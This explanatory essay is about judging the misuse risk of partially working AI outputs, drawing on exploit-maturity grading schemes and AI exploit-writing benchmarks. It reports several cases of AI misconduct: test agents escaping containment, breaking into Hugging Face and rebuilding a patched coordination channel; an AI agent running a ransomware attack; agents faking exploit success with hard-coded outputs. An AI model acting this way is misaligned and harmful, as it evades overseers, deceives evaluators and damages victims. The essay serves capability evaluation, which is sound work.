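# Partially working AI outputs that a human attacker debugs or completes: how to assess them

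## Between advice and a finished tool

People who assess AI systems for misuse often have to judge outputs that do not work. A user asks for a hacking program or a hazardous laboratory procedure, and the system produces a faulty one. The program stops with an error, or the procedure fails in the laboratory. Some faults make the output worthless, but a competent person could fix others in an afternoon. Developers, government testers and regulators need to know which kind of fault they are looking at, because the danger of an incomplete output depends mostly on what a person can still make of it.

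A well-documented case comes from human hacking. An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to do what an attacker wants. In May 2019 Microsoft fixed a flaw, known as BlueKeep, in the remote desktop service of older versions of Windows. That September the security company Rapid7 released an early exploit for it in Metasploit, an open-source collection of exploits for testing defences. Rapid7's *Initial Metasploit Exploit Module for BlueKeep (CVE-2019-0708)* (2019) warned that users had to enter the target's details themselves and that a wrong entry would crash the target. Attackers used the exploit anyway. According to Microsoft's *The new CVE-2019-0708 RDP exploit attacks explained* (2019), crashes of the service rose from 10 to 100 a day from the date of release. On machines that didn't crash, the attackers installed a coin miner, a program that uses the victim's computer to earn cryptocurrency.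 Sean Dillon, one of the exploit's developers, then found a likely cause of the crashes, a security patch that the targets had and the development machine lacked, and proposed a fix, according to SecurityWeek's *BlueKeep Attacks Crash Systems Due to Meltdown Patch*.

Suppose a chatbot writes a laboratory procedure for growing a harmless soil bacterium. The steps are in the right order, but the temperature suits a different strain, and the procedure doesn't describe how the culture should look on the second day. An experienced technician would notice the thin growth, change the temperature and carry on, while a beginner would see a slightly cloudy flask and not know whether to wait, start again or give up.

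An agent, meaning an AI system that runs tools, sees the results and acts again without a person relaying each step, can do some of the debugging itself. Its first draft of a program may be no better than a chatbot's, but it runs the draft, reads the error message, edits the code and tries again before any person looks. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from a Washington policy institute, describes how far this can go. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its own cybersecurity tests had escaped their isolated environment, exploited a previously unknown flaw and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Some weeks earlier OpenAI had patched the weaknesses that let its agents coordinate with one another, but the agents rebuilt the channel within days.

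### The vocabulary

An *artifact* is a thing that an AI produces and an attacker uses directly, such as a program. *Advice* is information about what to do, which a person must then carry out. A *partially working output* is an artifact or procedure that fails as delivered but that someone could make work. *Repair work* is everything a person must still do to make it work, including finding out that it fails. Failures can be hard to discover. The BlueKeep crashes, for example, never appeared on Dillon's own machine, and their likely cause became known about two months after the release.

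Whether an output "works" also depends on the attacker's goal. An exploit that crashes a server works for an attacker who wants the server down, but not for one who wants to mine cryptocurrency on it. A *threat model* states who is attacking, their skill and resources, the steps they take, and the harm they aim to cause.

The *baseline* is what the same attacker could achieve without the AI, using public tools and information. *Uplift* is how much the AI improves the attacker's chance of success or speed over that baseline. An AI-written BlueKeep exploit with a few bugs would give very little uplift to anyone who can already operate Metasploit. CSIS bases its account of dangerous-capability testing on the same comparison and wants testers to report the remaining human interventions and physical constraints.

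### Why two categories are too few

Most outputs lie somewhere between advice, which leaves all the execution to the person, and a finished tool, which leaves almost none, perhaps the choice of a target and the command to start. This was already true of the code that human researchers published. Assessors therefore can't simply sort outputs into advice and tools and worry only about the tools.

Much of that code consists of proofs of concept, which show that a software flaw is real but don't necessarily give an attacker anything usable. *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (2025) describes an experiment in which ten participants, in two groups, tried to reproduce 150 known flaws from public proof-of-concept reports. It lists reasons why the first attempt failed for 71 of the flaws. In 47 cases the report was incomplete, in 16 the participants had trouble setting up the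 environment, and in only 4 did the proof of concept produce an error when it ran. With further work, the participants reproduced many of the flaws they had failed to reproduce at first. A test that measured only first-try success would have scored all 71 the same as nonsense, and would not have shown that the problem was mostly in the information around the code.

Penetration testers, who are hired to attack an organisation's systems and report the weaknesses, deal with this gap in their daily work. *Why you need the skills to tinker with publicly released exploit code*, published by the security training organisation SANS, describes a public exploit that broke whenever the user's command contained certain characters. The writer, a tester who often modifies such code, considers this skill much of what separates professionals from "script kiddies", unskilled people who run other people's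 tools. Aitel (2017), in *Exploits are chameleons*, put the work at about a month per exploit for the commercial collection that Aitel's company maintained, and added that some exploits never become reliable in the field. That month produced an exploit that a customer could run with a few clicks. A criminal who needs the code to work once, against one network, can presumably stop much sooner.

The distance to a finished tool depends on the person as well as the output. CSIS describes this with a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and the ladder is the expertise, money, equipment and access the actor can use to reach it. A state or a trained expert starts with more rungs than a novice, so when AI adds some of the missing ones, the same addition can take the expert through the gate and leave the novice well short of it.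 In the invented laboratory example, the same text gives the technician a nearly finished procedure but leaves the beginner with much still to work out. The usefulness of published code also depends on who reads it. *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* observes that some reports leave out critical details because their writers assume the reader already knows the vulnerable system.

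### How computer security graded unfinished exploits

Security specialists needed a vocabulary for incomplete attack code long before language models produced any. The most widely used one belongs to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard for rating the severity of software flaws. Version 3.1 includes a measure with the name "exploit code maturity". CERT/CC's *Exploit Maturity*, a reference page from a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, sets out its levels:

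- **Unproven:** no exploit code is available, or the exploit is theoretical.
- **Proof-of-concept:** code is available, or a demonstration that is impractical against most systems. It does not work in all situations and "may require substantial modification by a skilled attacker".
- **Functional:** the code works in most situations where the flaw exists.
- **High:** the code works in every situation or already spreads by itself, as a worm does, or else an attacker needs no code because the manual method is widely known.

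An earlier version of the measure also described a skilled person finishing the job, with the phrase "substantial hand tuning by a skilled attacker" in the same place. In NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, the level is one of the factors that multiply the base severity score.

CVSS 4.0 renamed the measure "exploit maturity". It also merged the levels Functional and High into a single value, Attacked, as Qualys' *Understanding CVSS v4 and everything you need to know* (2023) explains. FIRST's specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, applies that value once anyone has reported an attack, even an unsuccessful one, or once tools exist that make exploitation easier. Proof-of-concept now means that code is public and the assessor knows of no attacks or such tools. Unreported covers flaws with none of these. An assessor without reliable information scores the flaw as if it were Attacked.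 The level definitions no longer refer to modification by a skilled attacker, although FIRST still notes that easy-to-use code adds unskilled people to the pool of attackers.

This change is sensible for a company deciding which patch to install first, since a report of real attacks is better evidence than an opinion about code quality. It helps much less with new AI output, which nobody has used in an attack yet. The assessor needs to know how much modification the output needs and from whom. The old wording addressed this, but only with the word "substantial", which could mean an hour of work or a month. Every version of CVSS also rates a flaw together with all the code that exists for it, and was not meant to rate a single piece of code.

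Metasploit's ranks do apply to single exploits. Rapid7 built a release around them in December 2009, and its *Metasploit Framework 3.3.3 Exploit Rankings* (2009) explains that a rank reflects how reliable an exploit is and how likely it is to harm the target system. Users could set a minimum rank and exclude exploits below it. The descriptions here combine Rapid7's *The Modules Page* and *Exploit Ranking*, the second of which adds success rates for the lower ranks.

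| Rank | Condition |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Never crashes the service |
| Great | Has a default target, and either detects the right target itself or checks the version first |
| Good | Has a default target, which is the common case for that type of software |
| Normal | Reliable, but only for a specific version that it cannot reliably detect |
| Average | Generally unreliable or difficult, but succeeds at least half the time on common platforms |
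| Low | Succeeds less than half the time on common platforms |
| Manual | Succeeds 15% of the time or less and in effect only crashes the target; or has no use until the user configures it |

Code ranked Normal may be as sound as code ranked Great, but the user has to know more about the target because the exploit doesn't work out those details itself. The bottom rank includes both code that almost never works and code that may work perfectly once someone configures it. A beginner gets little from either, while an expert may get a great deal from the code that only needs configuring. How reliably code works by default is therefore a poor guide to the repair work it needs. Graded benchmarks for AI-written exploits have some of the same problem, because they also award levels for how far code gets unaided.

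### Code broken on purpose

Some researchers published exploit code that demonstrated a flaw but was deliberately broken, so that unskilled attackers could not use it as a tool. Brian Martin, a security engineer, described the disclosure habits of the time in an essay for a system administrators' magazine. In a version on the website Attrition, *A Note on Security Disclosures*, he notes that published exploit code is sometimes "intentionally left broken in an attempt to foil script kids". A competent programmer can easily fix a planted error that would stop someone who cannot read the code. The practice was familiar enough that people suspected it even when code failed for ordinary reasons. When an exploit would not compile, macubergeek (2011), in *compiling exploit code*, first suspected "deliberately inserted syntax errors" and only then a mismatch between compiler versions.

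Difficulty excludes people who lack skill, though, including many honest users. *How Should Researchers Handle Exploit Code?* (Seltzer, 2004) reports that an exploit author with the pseudonym Johnny Cyberpunk stopped publishing, partly because of the risk of misuse and partly because many users did not know how to customise the code to make it work.

The protection also lasts only until somebody circulates a better version. *A Note on Security Disclosures* (Martin, 2000), a magazine article, compares the release dates of eight exploits with daily counts of vandalised websites. An exploit for a common file-transfer server appeared in November 1999, but vandalism did not spike noticeably until later. Martin attributed the delay to problems with the first versions of the code, and improved versions followed within weeks. The evidence is thin, because it rests on the timing of eight chosen cases,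 and Martin warns that the data prove only one piece of the puzzle. But the mechanism is plausible, and it has probably sped up. *Oh, what people would do with my knife?* (Al Alsadi, Kustosch and colleagues), based on interviews with 16 developers of proofs of concept, describes demonstrations turning into attacks within minutes of disclosure. A chatbot that corrects syntax errors on request would remove most of the protection that planted syntax errors used to provide.

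### Two ways to misjudge an incomplete output

One mistake is to treat a failed output as harmless. eWeek's *NGS Researchers to Continue Sharing Code* recounts that the creator of the Slammer worm used a template that a researcher named Litchfield had published with a warning about the flaw. Dark Reading's *Attackers Crib Exploit Code, But Net Benefit For Defenders* (2013) reports an analysis of 18 exploits in the 20 leading crime packs, which are kits for infecting victims' computers. The crucial code in every exploit went back to information from a researcher, a security firm's blog or someone else's sophisticated attack. Since some of those sources were complete attacks, the finding is better evidence that criminals reuse other people's work than that they often fix broken code. The BlueKeep attackers seem to have fixed very little. They put up with the crashes and profited from the machines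 that survived, and Microsoft expected more effective versions to follow. An attacker scanning the whole internet can tolerate a high failure rate, though it rules out a careful intrusion into one chosen network.

The opposite mistake is to treat a nearly finished output as finished, or to assume that an output works because it looks finished. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August 2026. Its acceptance rate for new exploits on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, had fallen to about 45%, from around 51% in the previous couple of years. The most common reason for rejection was that the entry contained no exploit, and many of those entries were AI-written summaries. The next most common was fake exploits, often AI-generated, that looked real but did none of what they were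 supposed to do. Such code is not partially working in the sense used here, because it has no working core, and "repairing" it would mean writing the exploit from scratch. The figures show that a professional-looking page is poor evidence of progress, but they are weak evidence about what a capable model gives a determined attacker, because people often post these fakes to build a reputation.

Code that demonstrates a real flaw can still be useless to an attacker. *Antiproof* (2026) distinguishes a proof of vulnerability, a test that triggers a flaw in isolation, from a proof of exploitability, an end-to-end test in which an attacker gains something against a deployed system, such as the ability to run code or read files. A proof of vulnerability may rely on privileges that no outsider has, other defences may block the attack, or the flaw may expose only a single byte of memory. An assessor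 who counts every proof of vulnerability as a working exploit could place a model above a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires extra safeguards, because of code that no attacker in the threat model could use.

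## Listing what the output lacks and who could supply it

To list what an output lacks, an assessor first needs a description of what a finished version would do. That description should come from the threat model, and ideally the assessor writes it before reading the output, because someone who has just watched a program print "success" will easily accept that message as the standard. For an attack program, the description covers what the program must achieve, on which systems, how often it has to work and what the operator must supply. For a laboratory procedure, it covers the product, its amount and quality, and the kind of laboratory. The assessor then checks the output against each item and writes down everything it doesn't do.

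Here is an invented and harmless example. An archive wants to move 40,000 scanned photographs to a new server overnight. The finished program must run without supervision, copy every file, check each copy against the original, and delete the original only after that check. A chatbot writes a program, and comparison with the description turns up five gaps:

- The program relies on a software library that the archive's computer doesn't have.
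- It looks for the photographs in a folder that doesn't exist.
- Its check compares the names of the files and ignores their contents.
- It loads every photograph into memory before copying the first one, which works for 200 photographs but not for 40,000.
- It needs a password for the new server, which only the administrator can provide.

The number of gaps is a poor guide to how much work is left. Installing the library takes a minute, but nobody may notice the faulty check until a historian opens a damaged photograph a year later. The assessor should also note whether each gap was found by running the output, reading it, or inferring that something must be missing, because a gap that was only inferred may turn out not to matter.

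### Five questions about each fault

Nobody can repair a fault they don't know about, so it matters a great deal whether the fault is easy to notice. The missing library stops the program with a message that names the library. A *silent fault*, such as the check that compares only names, produces no visible sign until someone uses the output for its real purpose.

Older language models could already fix many faults that produced an error message. *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on the separate stages of a penetration test. On average, 69% of the exploits ran without syntax errors. Among those that ran, the average score for achieving the intended effect was 26%. The researchers then gave the models 36 exploits with syntax errors, along with the feedback from running them, and the models got 62% to run within five attempts. The researchers didn't check whether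 the repaired exploits did anything useful. The newest Claude model in the study was Claude 3.7, so the percentages are out of date.

Gezgin, Das and colleagues (2026) measured silent faults more directly in *PoC-Gym*. They had AI coding agents write exploits for 20 known flaws in Java software. An automatic check accepted a program if it finished normally and printed a success message. In most runs the agent also received a suspected path through the code, and the program had to reach the end of that path. Of 338 runs, 116 passed, but only 65 of those programs reached the actual flaw, so 44% of the apparent successes were false. Some of the false successes had the expected result written into their own code, others built and attacked a small imitation of the vulnerable software, and one printed a success message whatever happened. The number of working exploits may be below 65, because a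 program can reach flawed code without exploiting it.

Faults also differ in how much of the output someone has to change. Missing settings explained nearly half of the failed exploits that Yang and colleagues examined. In one case the attack needed twelve settings and the model supplied four. This fault is local, and a person with the documentation can fill in the other eight without understanding the rest. In about a third of the failures, the models had changed or dropped unusual characters that the attack depended on, apparently treating them as typing errors. This fault is also local, but it is harder to spot because the wrong line looks tidier than the right one. A program that attacks its own imitation of the target has a fault in its whole design, so changing a single line won't fix it.

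Trial and error can resolve even a silent fault if tests are easy to repeat, safe and informative. *AnyPoC* (2026) describes a system that checks reports of software bugs by building and validating proofs of concept. About half of the candidate proofs from ordinary coding agents were invalid or didn't work, while AnyPoC produced almost none like that. The bugs were in programs such as web browsers and databases, which a researcher can run privately as often as necessary. An attacker often can't do that with the real target. A failed attempt on a live network may alert its owner, and a failed attempt with a hazardous material may injure the attacker. A private copy of the target helps only if it resembles the original. The BlueKeep exploit, for example, crashed machines that had a patch missing from the developer's machine.

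The strictness of the test also affects the result. When Gezgin and colleagues suggested no path to follow, 87% of runs passed the automatic check, and 37% still counted as successes after comparison with the flaw's true location. When the program had to reach a given path, the figures were 23% and about 16%. The researchers warn that the two sets of runs aren't cleanly comparable, since the path changed both the instructions and the test. Still, an assessor who hears that 87% of a model's exploits "worked" should ask how they were checked.

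An output may lack information, equipment, access or manual skill. Another chatbot can often supply the information, but not a centrifuge, a building pass or steady hands. Some laboratory skill is also tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and struggle to put into writing.

Finally, one fault can hide another. The archive's program stops at the missing library, so that run doesn't reveal that the file check is also wrong. Gezgin and colleagues traced some of their false successes to mistakes made before the agent wrote any code. In one, the agent had received a description of a general class of flaw instead of the particular flaw, and it wrote a program that never touched the vulnerable code, so debugging it would have been wasted effort. A list of gaps is therefore a minimum. The assessor should mark everything after the point of failure as unknown and go through the output again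 after each repair.

The table applies the five questions to invented examples.

| Question | Harmless software example | General laboratory example |
|---|---|---|
| Does the fault announce itself? | Yes: the program stops and names a missing library. No: a spreadsheet total leaves out the last row. | Yes: a liquid that should turn blue stays clear. No: a badly adjusted balance gives plausible but wrong weights. |
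| Is it local or in the whole design? | Local: a wrong folder name. Design: the program loads all 40,000 photographs at once. | Local: one mistyped volume. Design: the method measures all the protein in a sample when the question is about one protein. |
| Can someone repeat the test cheaply and safely? | Yes: run the program on copies of ten photographs. No: switch a live payroll system to new software on payday. | Yes: a colour test that takes ten minutes. No: a seed treatment that shows its effect after a whole season. |
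| What is missing? | Information: the file format. Equipment: a large enough disk. Access: the server password. Manual skill: rarely anything. | Information: the storage temperature. Equipment: a centrifuge. Access: an account with a supplier. Manual skill: moving tiny volumes without contaminating them. |
| Does it hide other faults? | The missing library stops the program before it reaches the faulty file check. | The sample spoils in storage, so nobody discovers that the measuring instrument is faulty too. |

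The answers matter mostly in combination. A local fault with a clear error message, in code that runs on a laptop, will barely delay anyone who can paste the message into a chatbot. A design fault that produces no error message and shows only in real use could stop an expert. Most faults fall between these two, and I don't think any formula for adding up the answers would be reliable.

### Outputs with no working core

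Some outputs contain nothing to repair. To check for this, the assessor identifies the essential step and asks whether it would succeed if everything around it were correct. Yang and colleagues found exploits that called nonexistent helper scripts. If such a script was only meant to format the results, its absence is a local fault, but if it was supposed to carry out the attack, the output is missing its essential step.

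Public code collections contain a lot of this material. In *The PoC Pollution Problem*, h0wdy and hrbrmstr (2025) complained that broken AI-generated exploits were flooding repositories and wasting the time of people who write detection rules. VulnCheck's 2026 review gives the company's reasons for rejecting GitHub repositories, which make up 14–20% of the exploit code it tracks in a given year. The most common reason was that the repository held no exploit, which covers empty placeholders, summaries without code, and scripts that only check whether a system has the flaw. Peterson says that AI is increasing the number of such repositories, and that a well-publicized flaw with a genuine exploit almost always attracts AI-generated imitations. AI-generated material appears in both the no-exploit and fake-exploit categories, so neither alone gives AI's share of the total.

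One of the fakes claimed to exploit a memory flaw in a library for secure connections. The code looked convincing at a glance, but it contained none of the preparation that such an attack normally needs and never used the type of encryption through which an attacker has to reach the flaw. Peterson recognised the fake by comparing it with what a real exploit would have to contain. An assessor can likewise compare an AI output with a description of the finished version.

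An output without a core can still be useful. A script that finds vulnerable systems doesn't attack them, but it may meet another requirement in the threat model, such as choosing a target. The assessor should judge an accurate summary as advice.

One empty output does not show that the next will be empty. In the Java experiment, the 65 programs that reached the real flaw covered 12 of the 20 flaws. An attacker needs only one working program, but has to recognise it among 116 that all reported success.

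### Specifying the person

An assessor can use the list of gaps to estimate danger only by considering who might fill them. In CSIS's ladder analogy, the rungs an attacker already has can include staff, authority, infrastructure and a way to distribute the result. The height of the gate in that analogy represents how hard the outcome is for that attacker to reach, not how bad it would be.

A harmless research project shows how much the value of an output depends on the user's existing ability to test it. CSIS describes researchers who used AI models to generate thousands of genome designs for viruses that infect bacteria, then synthesised and tested nearly 300 of them. Sixteen worked. A success rate of around 5% is good enough for a laboratory that can test 300 designs and tell which ones worked, but a person who can test only two, or none, gets very little from the same output.

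CSIS recommends comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can accomplish with and without a model. These four tiers are a reasonable start, but they mix skill with resources. A lone expert may know more than anyone in a criminal organisation and still have no money. "Novice" is also too broad, since it could mean someone who has never written a program or a software engineer who has never attacked anything. It's clearer to describe separately what the person has done before and what they have available:

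- **Skill:** tasks the person has completed without help, in this field and in neighbouring ones.
- **Time:** hours of work, and any deadline, such as the date when the target's owner is likely to install a patch.
- **Money and equipment:** what the person can buy, rent or borrow without attracting attention.
- **Access:** passwords, premises, suppliers and contacts that the person already has.
- **Other AI tools:** which models the person can use, with what software around them and how much practice.
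- **Baseline:** how far this person would get anyway.

An invented specification might read: "A computing student who has written web applications but never an exploit, with three free weekends, $200, a laptop, and any AI model that is free to download." The assessor then goes back to each gap and asks what this person would do about it. In the archive example, the missing password is not a gap for the administrator, but it stops a volunteer. The faulty check is dangerous for both, though the administrator is more likely to catch it, perhaps because they have moved an archive before and learned to open a few files at random.

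Access to other AI tools deserves particular care, because a second model can find the bugs in the first one's output. Anyday Security's *"No Public PoC" Is Dead* (2026) reports a test of GLM-5.3, a downloadable model, on flaws in web browsers and operating systems. Given only the official advisory and the patch, the model produced at least a reproducible crash for more than 200 of the flaws. Of the working exploits it built, 80% were for flaws that had no public exploit, and the median cost was $25.42. Anyday sells a service based on this work, and turning a reproducible crash into a usable attack can take much more work. Even so, a student can now get further with a downloadable model than with only a search engine.

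The baseline can include other AI models or leave them out. Including them shows what a new model adds to the tools already in circulation, which a developer needs to know before a release. But each model in a series could then look harmless next to the one before, while attackers became much more capable over the whole series. Comparing against a person with no AI captures that larger change. An assessor can report both comparisons, as long as they state the baseline for each.

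Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose testing three conditions: people with ordinary tools, the AI alone, and people with the AI. All three matter for partially working outputs. An AI whose code always fails by itself scores zero in the second condition, and could still make a large difference in the third. They measure uplift as a ratio:

*U* = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without it

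Suppose 2 of 20 people complete a harmless test task without AI and 8 of 20 complete it with AI. Then *U* = 40% ÷ 10% = 4. The ratio is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how high the success rates are, since a rise from 1% to 4% also gives 4. If nobody succeeds without AI and some people succeed with it, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the AI has given people a new ability. This warning can be false when groups are small, because even if none of 20 people succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

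Vaccaro and colleagues also want researchers to set other conditions in advance, including how familiar participants are with the model, what tools accompany it, and whether participants can use it repeatedly and learn from the experience. Repeated use matters a lot for repair work. A person limited to one conversation with a chatbot may never get past the first error message, but if they can come back every evening for a month, they will learn which of its answers to distrust.

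### Faults that do damage anyway

A fault can spoil the attacker's aim and still harm the victim. In the archive example, the program might fail at its task by damaging a photograph while copying it, then delete the original because the names match, leaving no intact copy.

Ransomware encrypts a victim's data so that the attacker can demand money for the key, which means the attacker must be able to return the data. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes a real ransomware attack that, in the security company Sysdig's assessment, an AI agent carried out entirely. The evidence for the agent's role is indirect but fairly strong. The attack code contained plain-language explanations of its purpose, and specific corrections followed failures within seconds. When the agent couldn't log in with an administrator account it had created, it issued a working fix 31 seconds after the failed login. Later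 it encrypted 1,342 configuration records with a random key that it displayed once and never stored or sent anywhere, so the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying. Because the encryption worked, no error message revealed the mistake.

Trend Micro concluded that the operation could not have produced a payout because the key was lost and the ransom note gave a placeholder instead of a real payment address. Clark is less sure that the address was a placeholder. It appears as an example in Bitcoin documentation, but it also belongs to an active wallet, so the operator may have chosen it. The lost key alone made the ransom demand worthless.

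Human programmers may well make the same sort of mistake. Check Point Research's *VECT* (2026) analyses ransomware that keeps only part of the information needed to decrypt any file larger than 128 KB, which includes most files that a business cares about. Smaller files remain fully recoverable, so an attacker who tested decryption on a short text file would have seen it work. Every known version had the flaw. Check Point Research suggests that either AI-generated code or an old code base could explain an unrelated oddity in the program, which is too little evidence to count VECT as an AI-assisted case. Computer Weekly describes a similar result with ransomware called Sicarii, which creates a new pair of keys each time it runs and discards the one that could unlock the data.

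The assessor should therefore record how each fault affects both the attacker's aim and the victim. The JADEPUFFER attack failed as extortion, but the same code was a finished tool for destroying a company's data. An entry reading only "does not work" would be badly wrong for a threat model about data destruction.

Attackers who want payment also have a reason to fix this kind of fault, since victims will stop paying once they learn that nobody can return their data. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER evolves*, reports that the same operator, identified by the contact address in the ransom note, returned to the same entry point with a purpose-built program that stored the key in a form the operator could unlock. Sysdig published this second report on 20 July 2026, less than three weeks after the first.

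## Scoring how far exploit code gets without help

A list of gaps describes only one output. To judge a model, an assessor needs many outputs scored in the same way, and they are easiest to get by letting the model work alone. The usual result is the *unaided success rate*, the share of attempts in which the AI's output works with no human repair. This is pass/fail scoring, so an exploit that is one step from working counts the same as an empty file. Graded scoring gives credit for each stage the code reaches. In May 2026, two teams published tests of AI-written exploits within days of each other, one using pass/fail scoring and the other using graded scoring. Both tests included several of the same models.

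### Pass or fail

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 tasks based on known flaws in real software: 520 in ordinary programs, 193 in the core of the Linux operating system, and 185 in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and related browsers. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to turn that input into an exploit that runs code without permission. To prove it succeeded, the agent submits a secret string, called a flag, which is stored on the test machine and which only such code can read. An AI judge reads the record of the attempt to check that the agent used the assigned flaw and not an easier one.

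Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access, passed 157 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 120 and the older GPT-5.4 passed 54. The other four models each passed 15 or fewer.

A pass means that an attacker in the same position would have needed no help. Failures are much harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 7 tasks, fewer than the 15 its predecessor Opus 4.6 passed, and in the records it often gave up early after deciding that the flaw was unexploitable. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds. Some tasks may be impossible, because nobody has a working exploit for every flaw in the set. Others only needed more time. Given six hours, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well past two hours. All these failures score zero. Wang and colleagues say that their measure misses partial progress, and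 they warn that skilled attackers could turn an agent's partial work into a complete exploit.

The pass rate also depends on conditions that a headline figure leaves out. GPT-5.5 captured the flag in 210 tasks, but in 90 of them it had used a different flaw from the assigned one. Excluding those 90 makes sense for a study of particular flaws, but an attacker who wants control of a machine would be happy with all 210. On the other hand, the main runs had standard defences switched off. When the researchers repeated the solved tasks with defences on, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 21 of its 120 and Mythos Preview in 45 of its 157. An assessor could therefore truthfully give GPT-5.5 a success rate of 23%, 13% or about 2%. (The last figure assumes that GPT-5.5 would not solve with defences on any task that it failed with them off.)

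### Sixteen checks on the way to a takeover

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests models on 41 known flaws in the browser engine V8, with its normal defences on. The agent receives a description of the flaw, the patch that fixes it, the source code and working copies of the engine, so the test covers building an exploit but not finding the flaw. Each run lasts up to 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking plus one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley chose to limit turns because a limit on time or money would penalise models whose providers are slow or expensive. Every model tries every flaw three times, and the main results count a check as passed if the model passes it in any of the three runs.

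The 16 checks fall into five tiers. For each tier, the table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model passed at least one check. The last row counts only the final check, which requires running code of the attacker's choice.

| Tier | Checks | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the faulty code | 2 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggers the fault | 3 | 27 | 24 | 37 |
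| Gains limited control | 4 | 13 | 12 | 35 |
| Gains wide control | 5 | 2 | 0 | 21 |
| Takes over | 2 | 1 | 0 | 18 |
| Complete takeover | (final check) | 0 | 0 | 18 |

"Limited control" means the exploit can read or change memory inside the engine's sandbox, a closed-off area meant to contain this kind of attack. "Wide control" extends beyond the sandbox. GPT-5.5 appears once in the top tier because, on one flaw, it passed the easier of that tier's two checks without running its own code.

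Ordinary programs do all the checking, with no AI judge. For the lowest tier, a tool records which lines of the engine ran. To check for a triggered fault, the grader runs the agent's code on the faulty engine and on the repaired one and compares the results. The control and takeover checks set challenges with random values that the agent can't know in advance. An exploit that only prints a success message, the kind of false success that Gezgin and colleagues found in Java exploits, therefore gets no credit.

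Reaching the lowest tier is weak evidence of an agent's ability, because the patch shows the agent where the faulty code is. Some patches also include a test that passes one of the easier checks. Each of the nine models in the study reached the faulty code on at least 38 flaws.

The models differ above that level. Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM 5.1, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7 triggered some faults but rarely or never gained limited control. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained it on 10 to 16 flaws each, but then nearly always stopped at the sandbox. Only Mythos Preview regularly got past the sandbox. Lee and Brumley doubt that a larger budget would have helped the others much, because the stalled runs didn't cluster at the 300-turn limit.

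The best argument for graded scoring is that all eight of the other models would have scored zero in the main runs if the study had counted only complete takeovers. Haiku 4.5, which triggered five faults but gained control of nothing, would have scored the same as GPT-5.5.

### Coaching and software

In a second set of runs, the test software sent the agent automatic messages. If the agent had submitted nothing for 50 turns, the software prompted it to submit whatever it had. At three-quarters of the budget, the software prompted it to concentrate on the highest check still within reach. If the agent stopped early, the software prompted it to carry on.

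The effects were mixed. GPT-5.5 gained limited control on 22 flaws, up from 13, but wide control on one, down from two. Opus 4.7 stayed at 12 flaws for limited control and got past the sandbox once. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 flaws to 8 for limited control, while about three times as many of its runs ended early because the connection to the model failed. Mythos Preview gained wide control on 27 flaws, up from 21, but its complete takeovers fell from 18 to 16.

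The drop from 18 to 16 may well be chance. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) count 21 takeovers across the coached and uncoached runs combined in Anthropic's report *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, so some coached runs succeeded where the ordinary runs failed. More attempts of any kind might also have raised the total.

GPT-5.5 completed no takeovers in the main runs. It completed one when run inside Codex, OpenAI's own software for coding agents, where the average run cost $10 instead of $51. Cheng and colleagues report two takeovers for this combination, based on the benchmark's online scoreboard. On either count, the improvement came from the software around the model, which an attacker can also choose. An assessor who concluded from the main runs that GPT-5.5 cannot complete a takeover would therefore have been wrong.

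### Newer models

The May results no longer cover the strongest models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported ExploitBench scores of 100% for GPT-6 Astra, 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70% for Claude Opus 5. On ExploitGym, the same models scored 42.4%, 30.3% and 22.0%. OpenAI ran its own models without their production safeguards, so their scores show what the models can do rather than what an ordinary user could get from them.

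The perfect score needs careful interpretation. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that it combines what the model demonstrated over five attempts per flaw, whereas Lee and Brumley used three. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw but took over the engine through another known flaw that it recalled.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company also worried that Astra had seen the old flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%. OpenAI describes these as results for running attacker-chosen code, the hardest check, so stricter counting may explain part of the fall from 100% to 39%. During the test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

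A test on which a model scores 100% can't distinguish that model from a better one. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that scores on several benchmarks used in early comparisons were close to the maximum, which made it hard to see how much better Mythos Preview was than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits. ExploitBench and ExploitGym showed the difference, but within four months scores on ExploitBench had also reached the maximum.

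Downloadable models have improved too. In May, GLM 5.1 gained limited control on only 3 of the 41 flaws. Later in the year, Jaeho Lee (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM 5.3 had turned published security fixes into working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox uses a different engine, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but the later one shows that the May stall was not a lasting limit on downloadable models.

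### Levels set by an AI judge

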